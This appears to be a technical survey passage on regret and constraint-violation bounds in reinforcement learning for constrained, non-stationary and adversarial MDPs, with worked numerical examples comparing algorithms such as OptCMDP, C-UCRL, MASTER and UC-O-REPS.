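Value iteration chooses the best action in each state separately. With a constraint this no longer works, because the cost that a policy can afford in one state depends on what it spends in the others. The usual solution is to plan with the occupancy measure q(s,a), which for average rewards is the share of time that a policy spends in state s playing action a. If the learner knows the model, it can find the best policy with a linear program:

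maximise Σ q(s,a) r(s,a), subject to

- Σ q(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ the limit, where c is the mean cost,
- Σ q(s′,a) over all actions a = Σ p(s′|s,a) q(s,a) over all s and a, for every state s′,
- q(s,a) ≥ 0, and all the q(s,a) add up to 1.

The second condition requires the policy to enter each state as often as it leaves it. In the two-state example with a limit of 0.55, the solution spends 55% of the time in high, 25% in low playing slow, and 20% in low playing fast. Dividing each share by the total for its state gives the policy, so in low it plays fast with probability 0.20/0.45 = 4/9.

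The problem is linear in q but not in the action probabilities. The learner is in high 50% of the time if it always plays slow and 60% of the time if it always plays fast. Averaging the two occupancy measures gives exactly 55%, but averaging the two policies, by tossing a fair coin in low, gives 55.6%, which exceeds the limit.

### OptCMDP: adding the next state to the variables

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) extends UCRL2 to constrained problems with episodes of H steps. Its algorithm, OptCMDP, is not given the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. Before each episode, it builds a Bernstein interval for every transition probability and a Hoeffding interval for every mean reward and cost. It then chooses a model within these intervals and a policy that together give the highest expected reward, while keeping the expected costs under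 that model within the limits.

For rewards and costs the choice is simple: OptCMDP uses the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible cost of every state-action pair. For the transition probabilities, it uses the substitution that Neu and Pike-Burke later adopted in their duality proof, and replaces the product of the two unknowns with a single variable

z(s,a,s′) = p̃(s′|s,a) × q(s,a),

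the expected frequency of a complete transition (with a separate variable for each step of the episode). Let β be the width of the interval for a transition probability. The condition p̃(s′|s,a) ≤ p̂(s′|s,a) + β then becomes

z(s,a,s′) ≤ (p̂(s′|s,a) + β) × Σ z(s,a,y), with the sum over all next states y.

This and the corresponding lower limit are linear in z, so the learner can solve the extended linear program with standard methods, then recover the policy and the optimistic transition probabilities from z.

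For example, suppose the estimate for a transition is 0.10, the width is 0.08 and the policy plays the action in that state 0.2 times per episode on average. In the plan, the transition may then occur between 0.004 and 0.036 times per episode. If the policy played the action twice as often, both limits would double.

While the true model is plausible, the best policy satisfies the optimistic constraints, so the plan promises at least the best possible reward. The policy's true expected cost can exceed the limit only by as much as the model understates it, and this error shrinks with each visit. Regret and constraint violation therefore have the same bound. With high probability, over K episodes, both are at most of order

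√(ΓSAH⁴K) + (√Γ + H)H²SA, up to logarithms,

where Γ is again the largest number of possible next states. (The printed bound has no factor A in the first term. That looks like a slip, since a constraint that never matters leaves an ordinary MDP, for which the lower bound contains √A.) The main term exceeds the lower bound for ordinary MDPs by a factor of √(ΓH). OptCMDP needs only the assumption that some policy satisfies all the constraints, and it does not need to know such a policy.

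### Bonuses and prices

The extended program has about S²AH variables. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is 800,000, and the learner has to solve the program before every episode. Efroni and colleagues give three variants that need less computation.

| Algorithm | Planning before each episode | Sums that the proof bounds |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | linear program with S²AH variables | positive parts only |
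| OptCMDP-bonus | linear program with SAH variables | positive parts only |
| OptDual-CMDP | ordinary optimistic planning at current prices | positive and negative errors cancel |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | evaluation and small adjustment of the last policy | positive and negative errors cancel |

OptCMDP-bonus plans with the estimated transition probabilities, adds a bonus to every reward and subtracts a bonus from every cost. This reduces the number of variables in the example to 8,000. The main term of the bound stays the same, but the second term grows to S²H⁴A(ΓH + S). For S = 6, A = 2, H = 10 and Γ = 3, ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term exceeds the second after about 550 episodes for OptCMDP and nearly 1.9 billion episodes for OptCMDP-bonus.

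The second term is large because OptCMDP-bonus has no equivalent of UCBVI's cap on the planned values. Efroni and colleagues do not see how to impose one on occupancy measures, and UCBVI's method of planning backwards from the end of the episode fails when there are constraints. They leave open whether an efficient solution exists.

The other two variants give each cost a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. With a weight of λ, the learner maximises reward − λ × cost, which is an ordinary MDP problem without constraints. OptDual-CMDP solves this problem optimistically in each episode, then raises λ if the planned cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below. OptPrimalDual-CMDP also adjusts λ, but it changes the policy only gradually, so it never has to solve a full planning problem.

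Both methods require that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit, though the learner need not know that policy. The slack is the difference between a limit and the policy's cost. If the slack is small, the correct weight on that cost can be very large, and the regret bound grows with it.

### Violations that cancel

A method that adjusts a price can satisfy a constraint on average without ever finding a good policy that satisfies it. In the one-state example with episodes of 100 steps, the limit is 50 per episode. The best plan is to play the first action throughout when the price is below 1, and the second throughout when it is above 1. OptDual-CMDP's price moves back and forth around 1, so half of the episodes cost 100 and the other half cost nothing, for an average of 50.

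Over 1,000 such episodes, the total cost equals the limit. But if only the excess in the expensive episodes counts, the violation is 500 × 50 = 25,000. Regret cancels in the same way, because the learner beats the benchmark reward of 50 per episode by 50 in the expensive episodes and misses it by 50 in the others. Efroni and colleagues prove that the signed sums grow only with √K for both pricing methods, which puts little limit on individual episodes. They believe this weakness comes from the methods and not just from the proof.

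Later papers call the signed sums weak and the sums of positive parts strong. A bound on strong violation implies the same bound on weak violation, but the reverse does not hold. In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) argue that only the strong versions make sense for a self-driving car, since extra caution on one trip does not make up for a crash on another.

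Even strong violation measures only expected costs. In the example, a policy that tosses a coin at every step has an expected cost of 50, and its actual cost is usually within about 10 of that. A policy that tosses one coin at the start of the episode and then repeats the same action also has an expected cost of 50, so it counts as keeping the limit, although half of its episodes have a cost of 100.

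### UCRL-CMDP in a run without resets

For the average-reward setting, Singh and colleagues propose UCRL-CMDP, which assumes known rewards and costs but unknown transition probabilities. At the start of each phase, it considers the pairs of plausible model and occupancy measure that satisfy the cost limits, and picks the pair with the highest average reward.

An older method planned using only the estimated model and occasionally took random actions. Singh and colleagues point out that there may be very long periods when no policy satisfies the constraints under the estimated model, so the method has no plan to follow. Searching all plausible models avoids this problem whenever the true model is among them, and also makes the random actions unnecessary.

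UCRL-CMDP replaces the doubling rule with phases of equal length, T^(1/3) steps, or 100 steps in a run of a million. This exponent balances two losses in the proof. If phases last T^α steps, there are T^(1−α) of them, and each may lose a fixed amount while the new policy settles into its long-run behaviour. Random variation in the number of visits during a phase adds a loss of order T^((1+α)/2). The two losses have the same order at α = ⅓, which gives an expected regret of order T^(2/3) for the reward and for each cost.

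The proof assumes a unichain MDP, in which every policy eventually settles in a single group of states. But the bound contains T_M, the longest average travel time between two states under any policy. RiverSwim is unichain, yet a learner that always swims left never reaches the right end, so T_M is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. In effect, the bound requires every policy to reach every state, as in the proof for the original UCRL.

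Singh and colleagues also let the user trade reward for cost by lowering the limits used in planning. In the one-state example, planning with a limit of 0.49 instead of 0.50 reduces both cost and reward by 10,000 over a million steps, so one unit of cost is worth one unit of reward. If each cost regret is multiplied by its optimal price and added to the reward regret, the expected sum is at least 0.015 × √(DSAT) in some MDP. The proof treats the constrained learner as an ordinary learner whose reward is reduced by its costs, each multiplied by its price, then applies the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues.

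The simulated wireless node had room for six packets, each transmission succeeded with probability 0.9, and the average queue had to stay below 4.5. Over 100 runs, UCRL-CMDP kept both reward regret and cost regret low. The competing method, which gradually adjusts its policy and a penalty on queue length, sometimes had lower reward regret but exceeded the queue limit by far more.

### C-UCRL with known transitions

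Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, want the learner to satisfy the constraints from the start. Their algorithm, C-UCRL, is given the transition probabilities but not the rewards or costs. They have in mind cases like a Mars rover, where we know how the rover moves but not which places are dangerous.

C-UCRL plans with the highest plausible reward and the highest plausible cost of every state-action pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, no true cost ever exceeds its upper estimate. Since the transition probabilities are known, the planned occupancy measure is also the true one. A plan that satisfies the limits with the upper estimates therefore satisfies them with the true costs. This guarantee covers every policy the algorithm plays, but it applies only to the policy's long-run average cost, so a short stretch of a run can still exceed the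 limit.

The learner must start with a safe baseline policy. Before it has any data, every cost could be 1, in which case no policy would meet a limit of 0.5. In the one-state example with δ = 0.05, the learner must try each action about 1,660 times to know the costs to within 0.1 at step 10,000.

C-UCRL also returns to the baseline policy later, because a pessimistic learner would otherwise never retry an action whose cost it wrongly estimates as too high. This requires a baseline that visits every state-action pair. In its k-th episode, C-UCRL plays the baseline for h steps and its own plan for (k − 1)h steps. With h = 100, a million steps contain about 141 episodes and so about 14,100 baseline steps.

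This schedule determines the regret. By episode k, the baseline has visited each pair a number of times proportional to k, so the errors are of order 1/√k. Over the episode's roughly k steps of planned play, these errors add about √k to the regret. Over √T episodes, the total regret is of order T^(3/4), or about 31,600 for a million steps, ignoring constants.

Zheng and Ratliff test C-UCRL on a two-armed bandit in which the better arm costs more than the limit. The best policy plays that arm 75% of the time, and the baseline plays both arms equally often. The share of plays C-UCRL gives the better arm approaches 75% and never exceeds it. Efroni and colleagues think such conservative methods perform poorly in practice and require too much prior knowledge.

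### C-UCRL with unknown transitions

The monograph *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* by Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai describes a different algorithm that is also called C-UCRL. It is given the rewards and costs but must learn the transition probabilities. It uses UCRL2's L1 sets and doubling rule, and plans optimistically over plausible models. To make up for this optimism, it lowers the cost limit by a margin proportional to √(log t / t), where t is the step at which the phase starts.

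Lowering the limit reduces the achievable reward, but not by much if some policy has enough slack. Suppose a policy has slack ζ and the margin is m. Averaging its occupancy measure with that of the best policy, using weights m/ζ and 1 − m/ζ respectively, gives a policy that satisfies the lowered limit. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the combined policy's average reward per step is at most m/ζ below the best policy's. In the one-state example, always playing the second action has a slack of 0.5. With a margin of 0.05, that policy gets a weight of 10%, so the combined policy plays the first action 45% of the time.

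The margins add up to order √T over a run, as do the model errors they have to cover. The regret is of order

T_M S√(AT)/ζ, up to logarithms and a smaller term,

and the total violation is zero with probability at least 1 − T^(−5/4). "Zero" here refers to the signed sum at the end of the run. The learner may exceed the limit early on and make up for it later. The original guarantee of Zheng and Ratliff is stronger in this respect, since it covers every policy along the way.

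The monograph also assumes that every policy visits all states, which excludes RiverSwim. The required margin is large: with T_M = 10, S = 6 and A = 2, and leaving out constants and a further term, it exceeds 1 until about step 81,000 and is still 0.32 at step 1,000,000. Costs in this setting lie between −1 and 1 and the limit is 0, so no policy can have a slack above 1, and the planning problem has no solution while the margin exceeds 1. The monograph suggests choosing a small enough margin, but the proof of zero violation relies on the larger one. A version with posterior sampling uses the same kind of margin.

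Removing the assumption about policies took longer. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, cover all MDPs in which the learner can reach any state from any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Before their work, efficient algorithms for this class only achieved regret of order T^(2/3). A 2022 method achieved √T by limiting the span of the values, but this makes the planning problem non-convex, and no efficient way to solve it is known.

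Prices cause difficulty here because every change of price also changes the values that the learner is trying to estimate. Yu and colleagues keep the reward function fixed and add the running total of the violation, z, to the state. An action that changes the total from z to z′ earns

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where Φ is zero for negative totals, then rises slowly at first and finally in a straight line. Over the whole run, the terms with Φ cancel except for the last one, so the learner maximises its total reward minus a penalty on the final violation. In the one-state example, the best plan overspends only until another unit of cost would add as much to the penalty as it earns in reward. It needs no randomness, because it can choose between the two actions according to the running total.

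Regret and violation are both of order √T, although violations may again cancel. The algorithm needs to know the slack, the run length and the spans of the biases for reward and cost. It runs in polynomial time, but it takes on the order of S²A T^(5/2) operations. For S = 6, A = 2 and a million steps, that is more than two years at a billion operations per second.

### What slack is worth

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, work out how much harder it is to find a policy that keeps the limit exactly than one that may exceed it slightly. They consider episodes of H steps and ask how many the learner needs before it can return a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. Up to logarithmic factors, the answers are

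- SAH³/ε² episodes if the expected cost may exceed the limit by ε, and
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes if it may not exceed the limit at all.

The first figure matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems, so a constraint makes learning barely harder if small violations are acceptable. The second is H²/ζ² times as large, with ζ now measured per episode.

This factor follows from the argument about margins. Lowering the limit by m can reduce the reward of an episode by up to Hm/ζ. To keep this loss below ε, the margin must be at most εζ/H, and the learner must estimate costs to that accuracy. Replacing ε with εζ/H in the first formula gives the second.

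In the one-state example with H = 10, the limit is 5 per episode and the slack is also 5, so keeping the limit exactly takes 4 times as many episodes. If the second action cost 0.4 instead of 0, the slack would be 1 and it would take 100 times as many. With no slack, the learner would have to estimate the costs perfectly.

To obtain such sharp results, Liu and colleagues had to replace a step in the analysis of UCBVI. That analysis assumes that the optimal policy is the best choice from every later state, which is false with constraints because the policy has to save on costs somewhere. Their algorithm uses prices to turn each planning problem into an ordinary one, and restricts the prices to a finite list so that the confidence bounds can cover all of them. It combines the policies for many successive prices into one random policy for the episode. When no violation is acceptable, the algorithm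 takes the slack as an input.

### Strong guarantees without a linear program

In 2020, OptCMDP achieved strong regret and strong constraint violation of order √K, but it had to solve a large linear program before every episode. In 2024, Müller and colleagues gave the first primal-dual method with bounds on both strong measures, of order K^0.93. Later that year, Stradi and colleagues reached √K with an algorithm called CPD-PO.

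CPD-PO sets the penalty for each constraint to one of two values. The penalty is zero if the current policy's optimistic cost estimate is within the limit, and (H + 1)/ζ otherwise, which is large enough that exceeding the limit is never worthwhile. In the one-state example with 100 steps per episode, the larger penalty is 101/50 ≈ 2. A step with the first action is then worth about −1 when the policy's estimated cost exceeds the limit and +1 when it does not. Because CPD-PO changes the policy gradually, the policy stays near an even mixture of the two actions instead of jumping between them.

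This simpler planning leads to a worse dependence on the episode length. If every state can occur at every step, the bound on violation is of order H⁴S√(AK) for one constraint. For H = 10, S = 6 and Γ = 3, this bound is about 140 times OptCMDP's. The regret bound also grows in proportion to 1/ζ.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) gives a stronger safety guarantee but a weaker regret bound. Its algorithm lowers the constraint limits by a margin that shrinks like k^(−1/6), where k is the episode number. Over K episodes, total strong violation grows at most logarithmically and strong regret is of order K^(5/6). The next table gives these rates for a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

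| Method | Year | Strong regret | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | 2020 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Müller and colleagues | 2024 | 380,000 | 380,000 |
| CPD-PO | 2024 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shrinking margins | 2026 | 100,000 | 1 |

The last row holds only for sufficiently long runs, which the constants make extremely long. With S = 6, A = 2, H = 10 and a single constraint with a slack of 5, the printed margin exceeds the slack for more than 10²⁵ episodes, and until then no policy satisfies the lowered limit.

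Both CPD-PO and the method with shrinking margins need the slack as an input, but a learner in an unknown environment will rarely know it. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) instead calculates upper and lower estimates of the slack from data, in problems where an adversary may also change the rewards.

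## What happens when transitions or rewards change over time?

UCRL2 never discards data, so its estimates adapt slowly to change. Suppose the learner in the two-state example has played fast in low 318,000 times when the action's probability of leading to high drops from 0.15 to 0.05. After another 318,000 plays, the estimate is still 0.10, twice the true value. The L1 distance between the estimate and the truth is 0.10, but the confidence set has a width of only about 0.03, so it excludes the true MDP and UCRL2's guarantee no longer applies.

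### Restarting on a schedule

Jaksch and colleagues handle change by restarting UCRL2 from scratch at times fixed in advance. Their Theorem 6 lets the environment go through ℓ different MDPs, each with diameter at most D. Regret now compares the reward at each step with the ρ* of the MDP in force at that step. If UCRL2 restarts at steps ⌈i³/ℓ²⌉ for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each time with confidence parameter δ/ℓ², then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

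65 × ℓ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) × DS√(A log(T/δ)).

To see where the exponents come from, suppose UCRL2 restarts every W steps. At most ℓ of the periods between restarts contain a change, and the learner may lose every reward in them, for a regret of at most ℓW. Relearning adds regret of order √W in each of the T/W periods, leaving out the factor DS√A, for a total of T/√W. The two terms are equal when W = (T/ℓ)^(2/3), and both are then ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3).

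With ℓ = 8 and a million steps, W is 2,500. The periods with changes add at most 8 × 2,500 = 20,000 to the regret, and relearning adds 400 × 50 = 20,000. The theorem's schedule has a similar effect without requiring T in advance, because its restarts gradually get further apart, but the learner still has to know ℓ.

For bandits whose means change ℓ − 1 times, Jaksch and colleagues cite regret bounds of order √(ℓT), up to logarithms. In the example, √(ℓT) is about 2,800, instead of 20,000. A learner in an MDP could reach the same rate if it knew when the changes occur, because it would restart only then and face ℓ separate problems of about T/ℓ steps each. The fixed schedule restarts 400 times for seven changes and can still use outdated data for up to 2,500 steps after each change. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, point out that using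 a fixed-size data window or a fixed discount on old data also gives ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) at best.

The constant in Theorem 6 is too large for the bound to be informative in any realistic run. With S = 6, A = 2, D = 10, δ = 0.05 and ℓ = 8, the bound falls below T only after about 290 trillion steps.

### Measuring gradual change

Counting changes is no help if the environment drifts. If the success probability of fast falls steadily from 0.15 to 0.05 over a million steps, ℓ is a million and the bound in Theorem 6 exceeds T. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the total amount of change instead:

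V = Σ over steps t of (max |rₜ₊₁ − rₜ| + max ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖₁),

where both maxima are over all state-action pairs. In the example V is only 0.2, because the probability of reaching high falls by 0.1 and the probability of staying in low rises by 0.1.

Their algorithm also restarts UCRL2, and the i-th period lasts ⌈i²/V²⌉ steps. Within a period, it widens the confidence sets by the amount that rewards and transitions change during that period. Every MDP that occurs in the period then remains plausible, so the optimistic values still differ by at most D.

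The extra width costs at most about 2D times the period's variation at each step. With periods of W steps, this adds up to order DWV over the run. Balancing WV against the relearning cost T/√W gives W = (T/V)^(2/3) and a regret of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3). For the drifting example, W is about 29,000 and each cost is about 5,800, leaving out the other factors. The full bound is

74 × V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) × DS√(A log(16S²AT⁵/δ)).

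No algorithm can improve on the exponents of V and T, which are already the best possible for bandits. But the learner must know the variation within each period, and that assumption is hard to justify for an unknown environment.

*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) removes this requirement in episodic problems. It starts from an algorithm that adds an allowance for drift to its value estimates. The allowance is the same for every state-action pair in a period, so omitting it doesn't change which action has the highest estimate. The estimates may then be slightly too low to be optimistic, but the proof can account for the shortfall. In the average-reward setting, omitting the extra width causes a more serious problem.

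### When no plausible model has a small diameter

The sliding-window algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) builds its confidence sets at the start of each phase from only the last W steps. A phase ends under the usual doubling rule or when the step number reaches a multiple of W. The learner needs to know only the total variation over the run.

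Combining data from different times can mislead the learner. Cheung and colleagues show this with an example that has two states and two actions, called red and blue. In the first MDP, red keeps the learner where it is and blue moves it to the other state. In the second, their effects are swapped. Both MDPs have diameter 1. Suppose the environment alternates between them every 100,000 steps and the learner happens to act as follows.

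| Steps | Action that moves the learner | Learner's state | Action played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100,000 | blue | 1 | red | stays |
| 100,001 | red | 1 | red | moves to 2 |
| 100,002–200,000 | red | 2 | blue | stays |
| 200,001–300,000 | blue | 2 | red | stays |
| 300,001 | red | 2 | red | moves to 1 |
| 300,002–400,000 | red | 1 | blue | stays |

In both states, each action has now kept the learner in place about 100,000 times and moved it at most once. A learner with a window of W = 400,000 steps therefore estimates that it can hardly ever change state, although at every step one of the actions would have moved it. With the confidence widths of Cheung and colleagues, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the highest plausible probability of moving is about 0.027. Every plausible model therefore has a diameter of at least 37, and this lower bound grows roughly in proportion to √W.

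UCRL2's limit of D on the differences between optimistic values relies on a plausible model in which travel between states takes at most D steps on average, but no such model exists here. Ortner and colleagues give a similar example in which the mixture of two MDPs has an infinite diameter. Both examples show only that the usual argument cannot rule out poor performance, not that it occurs. Theorem 6 avoids the problem because most periods contain data from a single MDP.

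Cheung and colleagues repair the proof by adding a constant η to the L1 width of every transition set. At the start of each phase there are two possibilities:

- The current MDP lies in the widened set. The optimistic values then differ by an amount of order D, and the extra width costs order Dη per step.
- The current MDP lies outside the widened set. The transition probabilities must then have changed by more than η within the window. This can't happen often, because the total variation is limited, so the proof can afford to give up all the reward in such phases.

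In the red and blue example, the current MDP lies outside the set for any moderate η, but the transitions have changed by a total of 6 in L1 distance within the window.

Leaving out D, S and A, the second case adds about VW/η to the regret over the run, the extra width adds Tη, and learning from only W steps of data adds T/√W. All three terms are equal when η = 1/√W and W = √(T/V), which gives a regret of order V^(1/4) T^(3/4). (The theorem has V + 1 in place of V.) Widening by a constant makes the exponent of T ¾ instead of ⅔. Proofs rarely need wider confidence sets, since tighter ones generally give better guarantees in a stationary MDP.

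If the learner does not know V, it can use a bandit algorithm to choose W and η. This method, called BORL ("bandit-over-reinforcement learning"), divides the run into blocks, treats each pair of settings as an arm, and scores the chosen pair by the reward collected in that block. Cheung and colleagues prove that the regret bound keeps the same order. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) uses the same technique to tune a method that adjusts its policy gradually.

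### Detecting change

To reach √(ℓT), a learner has to restart in response to change. It can easily detect that its current policy has become worse than expected, but it has more trouble detecting that an abandoned action has become good, because it rarely tries that action.

Wei and Luo's MASTER handles such changes by starting extra copies of a base algorithm, such as a version of UCRL2, at random times and scheduling them for different lengths. At each step the learner follows the copy with the shortest scheduled length and pauses the others. In a block of about a million steps, for example, roughly 32 copies are scheduled for 1,024 steps. Each new copy starts without old data, so it tries the abandoned actions again. MASTER restarts everything if a copy earns much more than the optimistic predictions allow, or if the rewards fall far short of those predictions.

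For bandits and episodic MDPs, MASTER's regret is of order

min(√(ℓT), V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T),

up to logarithms and other factors, and the learner needs to know neither ℓ nor V. This is the best possible rate.

With average rewards, the base algorithm still has to widen its confidence sets. It starts with a tiny widening η and doubles it until the optimistic values differ by at most 2D, so the widening becomes substantial only when the data conflict. This requires knowing an upper bound on D. If the learner knows neither D nor the amount of change, Wei and Luo also have to use BORL, which adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the regret. They leave open whether any algorithm can reach the best rate in that case.

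The next table compares the guarantees for a million steps, keeping only the factors of T and the amount of change. "Swaps" means seven swaps between the red and blue MDPs, so ℓ = 8 and V = 14. "Drift" means the slow decline of fast, with V = 0.2.

| Method | Must know | Swaps | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts (Theorem 6) | ℓ | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Restarts with variation | variation in every period | 24,100 | 5,800 |
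| Sliding window with widening | V | 62,200 | 33,100 |
| Sliding window with BORL | nothing | 62,200 | 33,100 |
| MASTER | D | 2,800 | 6,800 |
| MASTER with BORL | nothing | 34,500 | 38,500 |

The missing constants matter a great deal for MASTER. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) shows that neither of its two tests can trigger a restart in a run of a million steps. The first test requires a difference of at least 15 between average rewards and predictions, and the second at least 5, but both averages lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1. MASTER then only starts copies at random. The two tests can both work only in runs of at least 1.24 billion steps, or 143 billion for a two-armed bandit with the settings that Wei and Luo propose. The regret bound stays above T until about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps.

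In simulations of bandits with abrupt changes, MASTER consistently did worse than methods that restart when a standard statistical test detects a change. Gerogiannis and colleagues do not analyse the average-reward version of MASTER, but its tests have the same form, and their thresholds also grow with UCRL2's regret. MASTER therefore settles what is possible in theory for episodic problems but does not provide a practical way to detect change.

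### Rewards chosen by an adversary

If rewards may change arbitrarily in every episode, no learner can match the best sequence of policies. Suppose a coin toss before each episode decides which of two actions earns 1 and which earns 0. The best sequence earns 1 per episode, while any learner earns ½ on average. Regret is therefore usually measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight. Even this benchmark can be unreachable if an opponent affects the transitions as well as the rewards, as in the games discussed earlier. If the transitions are fixed, regret of order √K over K episodes is possible, even when the learner has to estimate the transitions.

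*Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) studies this problem with losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards. After each episode of H steps, the learner sees the complete loss function, including the losses of actions it did not take.

Always following the policy with the lowest total loss so far would fail. Suppose there are two actions, with losses of (½, 0) in the first episode and then alternately (0, 1) and (1, 0). From the second episode on, the action with the lower past total always has a loss of 1. Over K episodes, a learner that follows it loses about K, while playing the same action in every episode loses about K/2.

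Rosenberg and Mansour's algorithm, UC-O-REPS, changes its policy more gradually, by online mirror descent over occupancy measures. It chooses the next occupancy measure q to minimise

α × Σ q × loss + KL(q, previous q),

where α is a small step size and KL is a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term favours low losses in the latest episode, and the second keeps q close to its previous value. If there is one state with two actions, both played half the time, losses of 1 and 0 with α = 0.1 reduce the first action's share from 50% to 47.5%.

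UC-O-REPS handles unknown transitions by restricting which q the learner can choose. As in the extended linear program for constrained MDPs, q describes complete transitions (state, action and next state), so each q implies a transition model. UC-O-REPS allows every q whose implied model lies in L1 confidence sets like UCRL2's, and it updates these sets by the doubling rule. The learner therefore chooses a model along with its policy, as in UCRL2.

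The regret has two parts. Mirror descent contributes at most about 2H√(2K log(SA/H)), and errors in the transition model contribute order HS√(AK), up to logarithms. Learning the transitions therefore costs more than coping with arbitrary losses. The expected regret is at most

25 × HS√(AK log K).

Here S counts the states across all steps of the episode, because each state can occur at only one step. Ignoring the logarithm and the constant, the upper bound is √(HS) times the lower bound. With 60 states, 2 actions and H = 10, the upper bound falls below the maximum possible loss after about 82 million episodes. The method also covers other objectives, such as keeping the largest of several losses small.

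### Seeing only the losses of visited pairs

A learner usually observes only the losses of the actions it takes. When the transitions are known, the standard estimate divides each observed loss by the probability of visiting its state-action pair, and is zero in episodes without a visit. If the learner visits a pair in 10% of episodes and its loss is 0.5, the estimate is 5 in those episodes and 0 in the others, which gives the correct average of 0.5. Rosenberg and Mansour left the case of unknown transitions open, because the learner does not know the probability of a visit in that case.

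Later algorithms divide by the highest visit probability that any plausible model allows. If that probability is 12.5% in the example, the estimate averages 0.4 instead of 0.5. Underestimating makes rarely visited pairs look attractive, and the error shrinks as the confidence sets narrow. *Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) combines such an estimate with mirror descent when the transition model is a weighted sum of known models.

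All these bounds allow for the worst possible losses. In June 2026, Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, gave bounds that are smaller when the losses are easier to handle. Their algorithm updates the action probabilities in each state separately, which usually takes less computation than optimising over occupancy measures. When the learner sees only the losses of visited pairs, the regret is of order

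√(H³S²A × M) + √(S²A × Q), up to logarithms and smaller terms.

M is the smallest of four quantities:

- the total loss of the best fixed policy,
- the maximum possible loss HK minus that total,
- the sum of squared deviations of the losses from a fixed loss function, taking the largest deviation at each step of each episode,
- the total change in the losses from one episode to the next.

The learner needs no information about which of these is smallest. For example, if the losses change in only ten episodes, M is at most 10SA no matter how long the run is.

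Q adds up the variance of the next state's value over all steps, where the value is the expected remaining loss under the learner's policy. It is zero if transitions are deterministic, and uncertain transitions add to it only when the possible next states have different values. Li and colleagues prove that some regret of this kind is unavoidable. Even if the losses never change, so that M is zero, the learner still has to find out where its actions lead. But Q is at most about H times the total loss of the best policy plus the learner's regret. So if the best policy loses a hundredth as much, the regret bound falls to about a tenth in long runs.

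If the losses come from a fixed distribution rather than an adversary, and the best action in every state is better than the others by at least some gap, the same algorithm's regret grows only like (log K)²/gap.
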